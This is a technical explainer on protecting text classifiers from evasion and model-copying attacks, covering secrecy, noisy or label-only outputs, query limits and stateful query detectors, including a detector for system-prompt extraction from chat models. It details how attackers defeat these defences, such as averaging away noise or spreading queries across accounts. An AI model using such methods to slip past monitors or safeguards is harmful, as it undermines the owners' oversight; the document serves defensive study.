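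Secrecy helps somewhat here, because these attackers, like Lowd and Meek's spammers without test queries, can't tell which filler works. But Talos recommends removing invisible text before the classifier reads the message, a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. Knowing about it doesn't help an attacker unless they find a way of hiding text that the system doesn't detect. Barracuda found emails that combined several methods in case the filter detected one.

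### What secrecy costs the owner

A secret classifier gets fewer independent tests. An outside tester with only query access can find errors but can't show how well the classifier would resist an attacker with a leaked copy. Outside testing matters because, according to Carlini and colleagues, other researchers quickly showed most published defences to be ineffective, even though their inventors had tested them.

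The owner can give the weights to a few testers under a confidentiality agreement. This avoids most of the exposure, but readers then have to trust testers whom the owner chose and whose work they can't repeat.

Customers also need information about the models they use. Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks told IT Brew that organisations can no longer treat AI tools as black boxes, and should ask what a model learned from and how new input could affect its decisions. A customer who doesn't know that a news classifier has never seen stories about cryptocurrency can't anticipate that it will misfile them.

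Secrecy also makes appeals harder. Suppose a platform holds back a counsellor's post about gambling addiction because the classifier labels it "gambling". If the platform hides the category definition, the counsellor can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the rule covers such posts. If it hides the filter's existence, the counsellor may not know there is anything to appeal. Without an appeal, the platform misses a report of the error and may keep making the same one on similar posts. Attackers can work out the definitions from the labels anyway, so publishing them gives attackers little extra help.

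An owner who publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it, copy it and spend as long as they like searching offline for inputs that fool it. The owner can deploy a new model, but the old one still gives attackers a good substitute for it, especially if both share a base model and training data. Other organisations that adopted the published version may also keep using it.

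The developer of a filter that selects training data can limit the damage from releasing it by collecting the data first, so that nobody can alter the pages the filter has already classified. Authors can still prepare new pages for the next collection, so the developer would need a substantially different filter by then.

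## Returning less information per query

Even when the owner keeps the model secret, every answer reveals something about it. Changing the answers is easier than changing the model because it requires no retraining. From least to most strict, the owner can round the scores, add noise to them, return only labels, delay or batch the answers, or show no answer.

### Rounded scores

The table shows what an attacker would see after deleting one word at a time from the invented headline. The classifier's confidence for the full headline is 0.917. Confidence is "high" at 0.9 or above, "medium" from 0.7 up to 0.9, and "low" below 0.7.

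| Answer format | Without "shares" | Without "profit" | Without "bank" | Without "quarter" | Without "lifts", "in" or "third" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.870 | 0.917 |
| One decimal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bands | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Label | Business | Business | Business | Business | Business |

Rounding the scores to one decimal preserves most of the word ranking. "Shares" and "profit" tie for first place, "bank" comes next, and only "quarter" can no longer be told apart from the words that have no weight. The attacker can replace the first two in either order, then replace "bank", and the label changes after 11 queries, the same number as with exact scores.

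Here an attacker can use the bands to identify exactly which four words matter, even though bands look stricter, because deleting any one of those words takes the headline out of the high band. Every threshold that users can see acts as an extra decision boundary, and an attacker can see the effect of single words when a text is close to a boundary.

Rounding hides more from the attacker when a text has a large margin. If the bias were 0.4 instead of −2.0, the headline's total would be 4.8, and deleting any one word would leave a confidence of at least 0.96. Rounded to one decimal, the confidence would be 1.0 after each of the seven deletions. With two decimals, the attacker would see 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and could recover the ranking. Even with one decimal, the attacker could find differences by deleting words in pairs. Removing "shares" and "profit" would give 0.9, whereas removing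 "bank" and "quarter" would still give 1.0.

Rounding is also a weak defence against copying. An attacker can estimate the weight of "profit" by submitting an empty headline and then the single word "profit". If confidences are rounded to two decimals, the estimate is 1.37, close to the true 1.4. Rounding to one decimal gives 1.79, which is inaccurate but still identifies "profit" as a strong business word. *ES Attack* (2020), a study of copying image classifiers, found that rounding to two decimals affected none of the copying methods it tried. Rounding to one decimal weakened the paper's own method, but the copying still worked. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reported a larger effect on copying classification trees, because its attack told a tree's branches apart by their exact scores, and rounding made different branches look the same.

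### Noisy scores

Suppose that the owner adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every confidence. The true confidences without "shares" and without "profit" differ by 0.041, so a single reading of each will often put them in the wrong order. If the attacker submits each version n times and averages the readings, the standard error of the difference is

0.05 × √(2/n).

A standard error of 0.02 would make the gap about two standard errors wide. This requires n = 2 × (0.05/0.02)² = 12.5, which rounds up to 13 repeats. The seven deletions then take 91 queries instead of seven. Doubling the noise would quadruple n from 12.5 to 50.

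An attacker seldom needs that much precision. The attack on this headline has to swap both "shares" and "profit", so their order doesn't matter. Learning that "bank" matters more than "quarter" is useful and takes eight repeats at the same standard, but an attacker who gets this order wrong makes only one unnecessary swap.

Attackers' standard response to randomised defences is to average the output over many random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied this to image classifiers under the name Expectation over Transformation, in which the attacker optimises the average output instead of a single output. *Caliber* (2026), which designs noise to protect models against copying, proves a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs to cancel the noise on any one input. An owner can use such a limit to choose the noise, but an attacker who can make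 enough queries can still cancel it.

#### Noise fixed for each text

The owner can instead compute the noise from the text with a secret key. The same text then always gets the same score, so the attacker can't remove the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results. The attacker has to average over slightly different texts instead. Deleting or keeping each of the words "lifts", "in" and "third" gives eight versions with the same true confidence but different noise, and adding neutral words gives as many more as the attacker wants. This method is less accurate against a neural network, because even a neutral word slightly changes the true score.

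Fixed noise gives honest users consistent answers. Whether the noise is fixed makes no difference to an attacker who is building a copy, because they submit each text only once.

#### Scores that mislead

Two recent defences for image classifiers change the scores but never the label. One, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), multiplies the model's totals by a random factor, for example between 0.5 and 10. In the invented classifier, the headline's total of 2.4 could become anything from 1.2 to 24, and its confidence anything from 0.77 to almost 1. The label stays the same because the total keeps its sign.

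On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this lowered the success rate of a strong score-based attack from 100% to 60%. Averaging several readings per step partly restored the attack's success. In a test on smaller images, it succeeded on 40% with one reading per step and 55% with ten, but the average number of queries per success rose from 47 to 5,164.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) calculate false scores without using randomness. These scores point the attacker well away from the direction that would change the label fastest. On small images, the defence cut one attack's success rate from 99% to 31% with 1,000 queries per image. They also tested two attacks designed to get around such defences, and the better one succeeded on 30% of ImageNet pictures.

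That is encouraging, but an older defence of the same kind has already failed. Along parts of the attacker's path, it returned scores that moved in the opposite direction to the true scores. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it by having the attacker reverse direction after ten steps without progress. This raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, and the average number of queries from 115 to 2,946. The defence by Javeri and colleagues appeared only this month, and nobody has yet published an attack designed for it.

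It's also unclear how much of this carries over to text. Image attacks add up many tiny changes, which noise can easily hide. Deleting one word can change a classifier's confidence by 0.2, so a text attacker may need far fewer repeated queries. Neither defence affects an attacker who ignores the scores, as Dashtbani and colleagues say of theirs.

### Noise inside a news classifier

The most thorough test on news stories is in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Their defence, AdvFooler, adds a little random noise to the numbers passed between the network's layers and draws new noise for every query. It needs no retraining and adds about 3% to the running time. The owner increases the noise until accuracy on ordinary texts drops by a chosen amount, such as one percentage point.

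The noise is meant to disrupt the attacker's ranking of words, which is based on how much the model's output changes when each word is deleted. Hoang and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small, a word's measured importance follows a bell curve centred on its true importance. The curve is wider when there is more noise or when the model's output is more sensitive to the layer where the noise is added. If the curve is wide enough, unimportant words can rank at the top. In one AG News story, the most important word was "Airlines", but with the noise it appeared to be "Yesterday".

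The theorem also implies that an attacker can beat the defence by repeating each query and averaging the readings. The curve is centred on the true importance, so the averages will recover the original ranking. The limitations section says the paper doesn't consider such an attacker, but the appendix tests one on AG News. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | No defence | AdvFooler | AdvFooler, attacker averages, same query budget | AdvFooler, attacker averages, ten times the budget |
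|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |

When the attacker did not average the results of repeated queries, the AdvFooler defense added 13 to 15 points of accuracy under attack and raised TextFooler's mean number of queries from 317 to 701. Averaging on the original query budget made the attack less successful because the attacker ran out of queries before finishing. With ten times as many queries, averaging removed about two thirds of the protection. The undefended classifier did better here than in Jin and colleagues' test because the attacks could change at most 30% of the words.

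Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging is impractical. That depends on the owner's query limit. Their attacker could already send 50 queries per word of the story, and ten times that is more than 20,000 queries for an average story, which few services would overlook. But their attacker averaged every query, even when testing substitutes that made an obvious difference. Sending a 43-word story and each of its one-word deletions 13 times would take 572 queries, and the attacker could then test most substitutes once. The tenfold budget therefore probably overstates what a careful attacker would need, though nobody seems to have tried this on AdvFooler.

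#### Against labels and against copies

Unlike the image defences, AdvFooler can change the label of a text near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks finish. Under one such attack, BERT's accuracy was 58.3% without the defence and 78.8% to 85.7% with it, rising with the amount of noise. Hoang and colleagues submitted each supposedly adversarial text five times, took the most frequent label, and found that many of the texts had worked only by chance.

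The noise lowers accuracy on ordinary stories. Accuracy before the attack, calculated from the success rates the paper reports, falls from 94.2% without noise to 93.1% at the lowest of the three noise levels and 90.9% at the highest, which gave the best protection. The attack tested was also limited, because it relied on the first label it received for each text. An attacker who checked each promising text several times would have kept searching until one reliably fooled the classifier.

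The noise hinders the attacker's search more than it fixes the model's weaknesses. Hoang and colleagues gave a gradient attack the classifier's weights. The defended classifier's accuracy was 60.8% when the attack searched with the noise on and 48.3% when it searched with the noise off. An attacker with a good copy of the model can also search without the noise.

#### Random changes to the words

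Other defences randomise the words instead of the network's internal numbers, and averaging seems to help less against those. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) swapped random words for synonyms before classification and ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack with averaged scores on four data sets. The further drop in accuracy was "quite limited". A likely reason is that random synonyms sometimes undo the attacker's own swaps. Averaging then shows the attacker how a sturdier classifier behaves, whereas with AdvFooler it mostly uncovers the old one. (With enough random copies and a vote, this approach can even yield proofs of robustness.)

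Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, report that attacks reduced a review classifier's accuracy from 80% to between 0% and 44%, and that random spelling corrections, synonyms and deletions followed by a vote restored it to about 80%. But they made the adversarial reviews by attacking the undefended model, so the result is only weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who searches for adversarial reviews by querying the defended model.

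*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, covers three newer defences for text classifiers that add random noise or masks to a text and then have a model reconstruct it. It reports that no published attack has targeted any of them with knowledge of how they work.

### Labels alone

Returning only the label prevents attackers from ranking words by how much deleting each one changes the score, and it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. But label-only attacks can still fool BERT on most AG News stories with 100 queries if the attacker accepts clumsy wording. Hiding the scores may have little effect on an attacker with prepared swaps, like those of Enhos and colleagues, because the attacker has already used scores to choose them.

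Returning only labels is more effective against copying. He and colleagues found this when they repeated their extraction of the AG News classifier after altering the answers it returned. Each copy was trained on about 112,000 answers, and the last column gives the target's error rate on stories with typos chosen using the copy.

| Answers returned | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Error rate on altered stories |
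|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Softened scores | 94.5% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| Sharpened scores | 94.5% | 90.3% | 33.1% |
| Labels only | 94.5% | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Noise, level 0.05 | 94.3% | 90.1% | 40.3% |
| Noise, level 0.20 | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Noise, level 0.50 | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% |

When the target returned only labels, the copy's accuracy fell by just half a point, but far fewer of its adversarial texts worked on the target. The copy's accuracy therefore understated the defence's effect. If random typos alone cause an error rate of about 19%, the rough estimate given earlier, hiding the scores halved the copy's contribution to the target's error rate, from about 28 points to 14. On blog posts in ten topics, the target's error rate fell from 64.9% to 51.4%.

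Softening pulls the scores closer together without changing their order. For example, dividing the invented headline's total by five turns a confidence of 0.917 into 0.618. Softening helped the attacker, probably because the copy then learned more from the scores of the losing topics. Sharpening, which pushes the scores further apart, worked as well as returning only labels. Returning only labels is still safer, because an attacker who guessed the sharpening factor could reverse the calculation and recover the original scores, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

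Moderate noise hindered copying slightly less than returning labels alone, and it lowered the target's accuracy by 0.2 points. Only the highest noise level hindered copying much more, and it made the service nearly useless. At that level, the copy was 12.6 points more accurate than the noisy answers it had learned from, because training on thousands of texts averages out the errors. Chen and colleagues also found in their follow-up that noise prevents copying only when it severely degrades the service.

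The noisy service already misclassified 23.6% of unaltered stories, so the 20.0% in the last row can't be its error rate. He et al. presumably submitted the altered stories to the target without the noise. Users of the noisy service would therefore have seen more errors than the row suggests.

### Late and pooled answers

Delaying answers slows an attack according to how many rounds of queries it needs, not how many queries are in each round. The label-only attack on the invented headline needs two rounds, one for the original and the fully swapped version, and one for the four restorations. If a platform shows its decisions once a day, the attack takes two days. TextFooler could submit all its deletions in one round, but it would then need a round for each word it tries to replace. It typically changes nine or ten words in a news story, so it would need at least ten days. Collecting answers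 to build a copy of the model takes only one round if the attacker chooses all the texts in advance. Delay therefore works best against attackers whose text will soon be out of date.

With pooled answers, the owner reports only a total, such as the number of posts held out of a batch of 20. An attacker who controls the whole batch can fill it with 19 posts whose labels they already know, and the total then reveals the label of the last one. If the other 19 posts come from strangers and each has a 5% chance of being held, the number held varies with a standard deviation of 0.95, while the attacker's own post adds at most one. Submitting that post in four batches and averaging the totals brings the standard error below 0.5, which is usually enough to tell whether the post was held, provided the attacker knows the normal rate. In this example, the attacker needs about four times as many queries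 when posts are pooled with strangers' posts, and larger batches increase that number further.

### No visible answer

If the attacker sees nothing, only guessing and substitute models remain. But most classifiers exist to make something happen, and the attacker can often observe the result:

- **Delivery.** A spammer can check a test account, as in Lowd and Meek's attack. Someone whose post seems to be online can look for it from a second account.
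- **Error messages.** "Your post mentions gambling" gives away the label. If a keyword list and a classifier produce different messages, the attacker also learns which of them to work on.
- **Reach.** A platform that shows doubtful posts to fewer people turns the number of views into a noisy score.
- **Response time.** If only flagged texts go to a second, slower check, a late reply shows that the first check flagged the text.

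Timing is noisy, but the attacker can reduce the noise by averaging here too. Suppose the second check takes 30 milliseconds and network delays vary with a standard deviation of 60. Sixteen readings reduce the standard error to 15 milliseconds, half the difference the attacker is looking for. The owner can stop timing from revealing this by sending every reply after the same fixed time, and can use one message for all refusals, but delivery is much harder to disguise.

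### What honest users lose

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* points out that the reduced answers must still be useful to legitimate customers. Many need scores to decide which texts a person should check. Suppose a newsroom sends every story with a confidence below 0.6 to an editor. If the scores carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a story at 0.55 has a 16% chance of skipping the editor, and a story at 0.65 has the same chance of being sent to the editor unnecessarily. If the classifier returns only labels, the newsroom can't sort its stories this way.

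Defences that preserve the label can still make the scores unreliable. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on small images, random scaling raised the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7% to 4.0%. Javeri and colleagues' defence changed the scores more, by an average of 0.58 on ImageNet when added up over all classes, against 0.33 for random scaling. With two topics, a total change of 0.58 could turn scores of 0.917 and 0.083 into 0.627 and 0.373. AdvFooler kept the scores more reliable, and on AG News the gap shrank from 3.9% to 2.3%. However, it can give two identical stories different labels.

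Reasons for a decision are harder to give safely than scores. An explanation that highlights "shares", "profit" and "bank" reveals in one query how words rank by their influence on the classifier. Naming the category and the rule behind it is safer and still lets the author of a wrongly held post appeal.

A classifier's owner can show the public only labels and reserve exact scores for its reviewers and a few contracted customers. People who need the scores can still use them, but the restriction only works if the scores don't leak. Proofpoint's scores, for example, reached outsiders through bounced emails.

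## Limiting queries and detecting probing

An attacker who needs only labels and can submit enough texts can search for one that fools the classifier, even if each answer reveals very little. The classifier's owner can charge for queries, limit how many each account may send, or look for series of texts that resemble such a search.

### What queries cost

In 2022, Li and Yang estimated that producing one adversarial text would cost an attacker $0.50 to $1 on Google's cloud service, assuming 1,000 queries of 500 characters each. They counted this as 500 billing units, but Google rounds every request up to 1,000 characters, so the attack would use 1,000 units and cost about twice as much.

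Querying a commercial topic classifier is still cheap. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists the first 30,000 units of topic classification each month as free. The next 220,000 cost $2 per 1,000, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. TextFooler's average of 357 queries per AG News story would cost $0.71 at the paid rate, and the free allowance would cover 84 stories a month. The 112,000 queries He and colleagues used to build their copy would cost $164 in a single month, or nothing if the attacker spread them evenly over four.

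Raising prices hurts honest customers more than attackers. If Google charged ten times as much, the attacker would pay about $7 per story, while a newsroom that classifies 2,000 short items a day would pay $600 a month instead of $60.

An attacker who can reuse a successful text also spreads the cost over every use. If a spammer spends $0.71 searching for a disguised message and sends it to 100,000 people, the search costs less than a thousandth of a cent per recipient. The owner can limit this reuse by blocking a text and its close variants once someone reports it, which forces the spammer to pay for a new search. But the swaps that worked in the old message may work in the next one, so later searches can take fewer queries.

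### Limits on each account

Many gates charge nothing. A platform that checks posts for gambling can't bill its users for each check, but it can limit how many posts they submit. If an attack needs Q queries, each account may send L per day and the attacker has n accounts, the attack takes

days = Q / (L × n), rounded up.

With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 300 queries takes three days with one account or one day with three. The table applies the same limit to attacks from earlier sections.

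| Attack | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only search, clumsy wording accepted | 100 | 1 day | 1 day |
| TextFooler, average AG News story | 357 | 4 days | 1 day |
| CLARE, average AG News story | 8,113 | 82 days | 9 days |
| Building a copy | 112,000 | 1,120 days | 112 days |

A query limit barely slows a spammer who accepts clumsy wording, but it seriously hinders an attacker trying to copy the model. It also encourages attackers to use their queries more carefully. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a text attack designed for small query budgets. It uses the results of earlier queries and a statistical test to decide when a new one is worthwhile. They report that it did several times better than competing attacks when queries were limited.

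A limit low enough to stop a search would also stop the newsroom with 2,000 items a day. The owner can give verified customers a higher limit, but then a stolen customer account becomes more useful to an attacker. Alternatively, the owner can limit only the number of similar texts. The newsroom's 2,000 items are mostly about different things, whereas an attacker's 300 queries are versions of one story.

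### How stateful detection works

Stateful detection means spotting an attack from the sequence of queries instead of from any single query. It takes five steps:

1. Convert each new query into a form that is easy to compare, such as a set of words, a list of codes or a vector.
2. Compare it with stored queries and measure how similar it is to the closest ones.
3. Check the similarity against a threshold, which the owner has set so that honest queries rarely exceed it.
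4. If the query exceeds the threshold, refuse it, ban the account or ask a person to review the activity.
5. Add the query to the store and delete the oldest entries.

Other detectors judge each text by itself. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) replaces a text's rare words with more common words of similar meaning to estimate whether the text is adversarial. This method is suited to detecting attacks like TextFooler, which replaces words with much rarer ones. Unlike stateful detection, it can catch a text that the attacker prepared offline, but it doesn't detect a search that uses common words.

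#### A separate history for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for image classifiers that keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network turns every image into a short vector, and is trained to give similar vectors to an image and a slightly rotated or shifted copy of it. The detector averages the distances from a new query to its nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the average is too small, the system bans the account.

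The threshold was set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if someone submitted them in random order. Protection was measured by the number of times the detector catches an attack before it succeeds, since each detection gets the account banned and the attacker needs a new one. If an attack triggers 20 bans and every account requires a phone number that costs 50 cents, the bans add $10 to the cost of the attack.

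Averaging over many neighbours keeps the detector from flagging a user who happens to submit two similar pictures, but it also gives a short attack time to finish. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detector uses 50 neighbours. Attacks on images typically need thousands of queries, but Enhos and colleagues' prepared swaps needed an average of 27 per review, so most of the 50 neighbours would be unrelated texts.

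#### One store for everybody

An attacker can also split the queries among accounts. With 300 queries spread evenly over 100 accounts, each account's history contains only three versions of the story. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can get as many accounts as they like, so its detector compares each query with those from all users.

Comparing vectors would take too long with millions of queries, so Blacklight uses hashes, short codes that are easy to compute from an input but hard to reverse. It rounds the pixel values, divides the image into overlapping strips and computes a hash of each. Fifty of these hashes form the image's fingerprint. If the fingerprint shares too many hashes with a stored one, Blacklight refuses the query. It doesn't need to ban the account, because it would also refuse the query from a new account.

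A shared store has more opportunities for chance matches. Say that two unrelated queries have a one in 10 million chance of looking similar. A new query then has a 0.001% chance of matching something in an account history of 100 queries, but a 9.5% chance in a shared store of a million:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095.

The owner therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a smaller store. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store every day or two, which also saves space, but a patient attacker can wait for each clearing before sending another query. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate from Blacklight's designers that even the fastest successful image attack would then take about three years. Text attacks would take less time because they need fewer queries; at one query a day, a search of 100 queries would finish in just over three months.

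A shared store also lets one user's queries affect another's. Someone who knows the wording of a rival's press release could submit versions of it first, so that the detector refuses the rival's submission.

### Similar texts in ordinary use

Word overlap is a simple measure of similarity. It is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If an attacker changes one word in a story with 43 distinct words, the original and the altered version share 42 of 44 words, an overlap of 0.95. Two altered versions that each change a different word share 41 of 45, or 0.91. Unrelated stories of this length might share only eight common words out of 78, or 0.10. A threshold of 0.8 would easily separate the attacker's queries from unrelated stories.

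But legitimate users also submit many nearly identical texts. Quarterly earnings reports, weather forecasts and match results follow templates, and journalists submit several drafts of a story. The table compares texts with the invented headline "Bank profit lifts shares in third quarter".

| Second text | Source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Bank profit lifts shares in fourth quarter | Newsroom, three months later | 6/8 = 0.75 |
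| Bank earnings lifts shares in third quarter | Attacker, one swap | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Shares rise as bank reports profit for third quarter | Attacker or editor, paraphrase | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Lender earnings lifts stock in third quarter | Attacker, finished text | 4/10 = 0.40 |

No threshold can separate the newsroom's next headline from the attacker's first swap. A detector could wait until it has seen, say, 20 similar texts in a day. Few editors write 20 drafts of a headline, so it would rarely flag them. But the attacker could send 19 queries before the detector reacts, and the search on this headline takes only 11.

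Paraphrases are even harder to match. Moraffah and Liu's attack, which rewords whole sentences, succeeded against BERT on 81.2% of AG News stories. The reworded versions of a story may share too few words for an overlap test to link them. Comparing vectors from a sentence encoder would probably work better because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, but two newspapers' reports on the same event would also have similar vectors.

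### Queries for building a copy

The similarity test has little to detect when an attacker builds a copy from unrelated news articles, as He and colleagues did, but some detectors are designed to detect copying. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, describe two that work on images. PRADA checks whether the pattern of a user's consecutive queries departs from a bell curve, and SEAT trains a network to recognise similar queries and link them to an account. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, note that SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. They attribute this to attacks that make new queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which an attacker with an archive of news articles doesn't need to do.

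*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes monitoring systems that learn how legitimate users usually behave and flag unusual activity, though they need regular updates as attacks become subtler. If a new account submits 112,000 articles in a week, that is unusual for a blogger but not for a news aggregator. Limits on the total number of queries are more useful here because they apply whether or not the texts resemble each other.

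If the attacker has a copy of the model, there may be almost nothing to detect. Chen and colleagues say their method can't catch attacks that search entirely offline, and suggest combining it with a more robust classifier. In *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) assume that websites can easily spot hundreds of nearly identical queries, and that attackers will therefore work on a local copy. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether websites can spot the queries.

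### Results on images

Almost all the evidence comes from images. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks that normally need thousands of queries. Blacklight detected most of them within two to six queries, and all of them in fewer than 40 on average. When attackers continued after being detected, Blacklight reduced their success rate to 0%, while the detector that keeps a separate history for each account left it at 78% to 100%. That detector clears an account's history after each alarm, so it flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack, whereas Blacklight flagged more than 90% for all but one type of attack.

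These attackers didn't adapt enough to the defence. Feng and colleagues tested attacks that do adapt, and the best raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four detectors, including Blacklight. Variations of the detectors didn't stop these attacks. In January 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reported a new image attack that Blacklight never detected, although it detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

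#### Why a stricter threshold isn't enough

Lowering the similarity needed for an alarm catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda and colleagues derived a limit on how well a detector can do. In their simplest model, it raises an alarm only when a query's rounded features exactly match those of a stored query. Let a be the false alarm rate, and e the chance that the attacker's change is large enough to give the query different features. Then

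detection rate ≤ 1 − e × (1 − a).

If 40% of the attacker's changes are large enough and the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most about 60% of the queries. Coarser rounding makes e smaller, but more queries from honest users then match each other. Tests on up to a million images confirmed the trade-off. At a given false alarm rate, Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, caught fewer queries when the attacker made larger changes.

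The limit applies to single queries, so a detector can still improve by looking at the whole sequence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one. An attacker tries many variations of one input, moves to a better one and tries variations of that, so the links form a tree. Queries from honest users form looser groups. A statistical filter dismisses most of these, and a neural network examines the structure of the rest. On four image data sets, the adaptive attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The false positive rate was 0.04%.

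#### The timing pattern of scores

A detector can also use the classifier's scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a surveillance camera, which sends many similar frames that an ordinary detector may mistake for an attack. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores in an attack depend on each other over time, while the scores for the camera's frames should not.

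The detector by Lee and colleagues first groups similar queries, then checks the scores in each group for this pattern. It can use a looser similarity test because checking the scores removes many of the false alarms. In tests published in June 2026, it had a true positive rate of up to 1.00 with a false positive rate of at most 0.06. A competing detector reached a true positive rate of 0.97 with a false positive rate of 0.42. Lee and colleagues also report that their detector withstood the adaptive attack from 2023.

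For text, the pattern may be less distinctive. If a platform holds back a counsellor's post about gambling addiction, the counsellor might keep rewriting it until it appears. These queries would resemble one another, depend on earlier answers and move steadily away from the gambling label, as an attacker's would.

### Results on text

No one seems to have published a test of stateful detection on a topic classifier. Li and colleagues left text to future work when they introduced Blacklight.

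*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), published this month, is the closest test. It introduces AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a chat model's hidden instructions. AdvGuard checks each message individually and then, much like Query Provenance Analysis, uses a sentence encoder to link it to the most similar earlier message. If a group of linked messages is unusually similar overall, a neural network checks whether the group's structure looks like an attack.

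In tests with ordinary conversations of several turns, AdvGuard caught all the attacks, with false positive rates of 1.34% to 3.42% and an average processing time of 33 milliseconds per message. This suggests that sequence detection can work on text at a practical speed, but it doesn't show how well it would detect word swaps in news stories, where both the attacks and the honest traffic are different. AdvGuard also uses a check designed to recognise suspicious requests, which may help less with news stories because a story about a bank, for example, isn't suspicious in itself.

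Nayan and colleagues keep a separate history for each session. Their study excludes attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, which is the simplest way around an account limit.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose a service has 100,000 active accounts a day, 100 of them are searching for adversarial texts, and a detector catches all 100. False alarms will outnumber real ones if the detector flags more than about 0.1% of the honest accounts.

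| False positive rate | Source of the rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Li and colleagues, images | 40 | 71% |
| 0.1% | Chen and colleagues, images | 100 | 50% |
| 1.34% | Nayan and colleagues, chats, lowest | 1,339 | 7% |
| 3.42% | Nayan and colleagues, chats, highest | 3,417 | 3% |
| 6% | Lee and colleagues, images, maximum | 5,994 | 1.6% |

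The published rates count different things, such as single queries or whole sequences, so applying them all to accounts is only illustrative. At 6%, reviewers who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 200 hours a day to find the 100 attackers.

If the rate applies to single queries, heavy users suffer most. At 0.1% per query, a newsroom with 2,000 items a day would trigger about two false alarms daily. If every alarm led to a ban and the alarms were independent, the newsroom would have an 86% chance of losing its account on the first day:

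1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 0.86.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a false-positive rate below 0.1% may be necessary. Their method of setting the threshold could also be too optimistic for text, because a training set of separate stories contains few of the drafts, corrections and repeated templates that real users submit. An owner can get a better estimate by running the detector on a few weeks of past queries without acting on its alarms, then checking a sample of the accounts it flags.

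How the owner responds to an alarm should depend on how often the alarms are wrong. Slowing down an account for an hour does little harm to an honest user, so the owner can do it on weak evidence. A ban needs stronger evidence, such as repeated alarms about different texts or a reviewer's decision.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker learns from a refusal that the detector classed two texts as similar. Feng and colleagues identify this leak as the basic weakness of the detectors they defeated. An error message such as "Too similar to an earlier submission" makes the leak worse by revealing what the detector measures.

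Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. But the attacker can use those extra queries. A delay of up to 50 queries would add little to an image attack that needs thousands, but it could be enough to finish a search on a short text.

When Wang and colleagues' detector matches a new query to an earlier one, it can repeat the earlier answer instead of refusing the query. It compares images using a neural network trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, and it caught more than 99% of attacks within five queries on average.

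Deleting any one of the seven words in the invented headline leaves an overlap of 6/7, or 0.86, with the original. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so each deletion would return the original's confidence of 0.917, and the attacker couldn't tell which words matter. An honest user would hardly notice, since a headline about the fourth quarter should get the same topic as one about the third.

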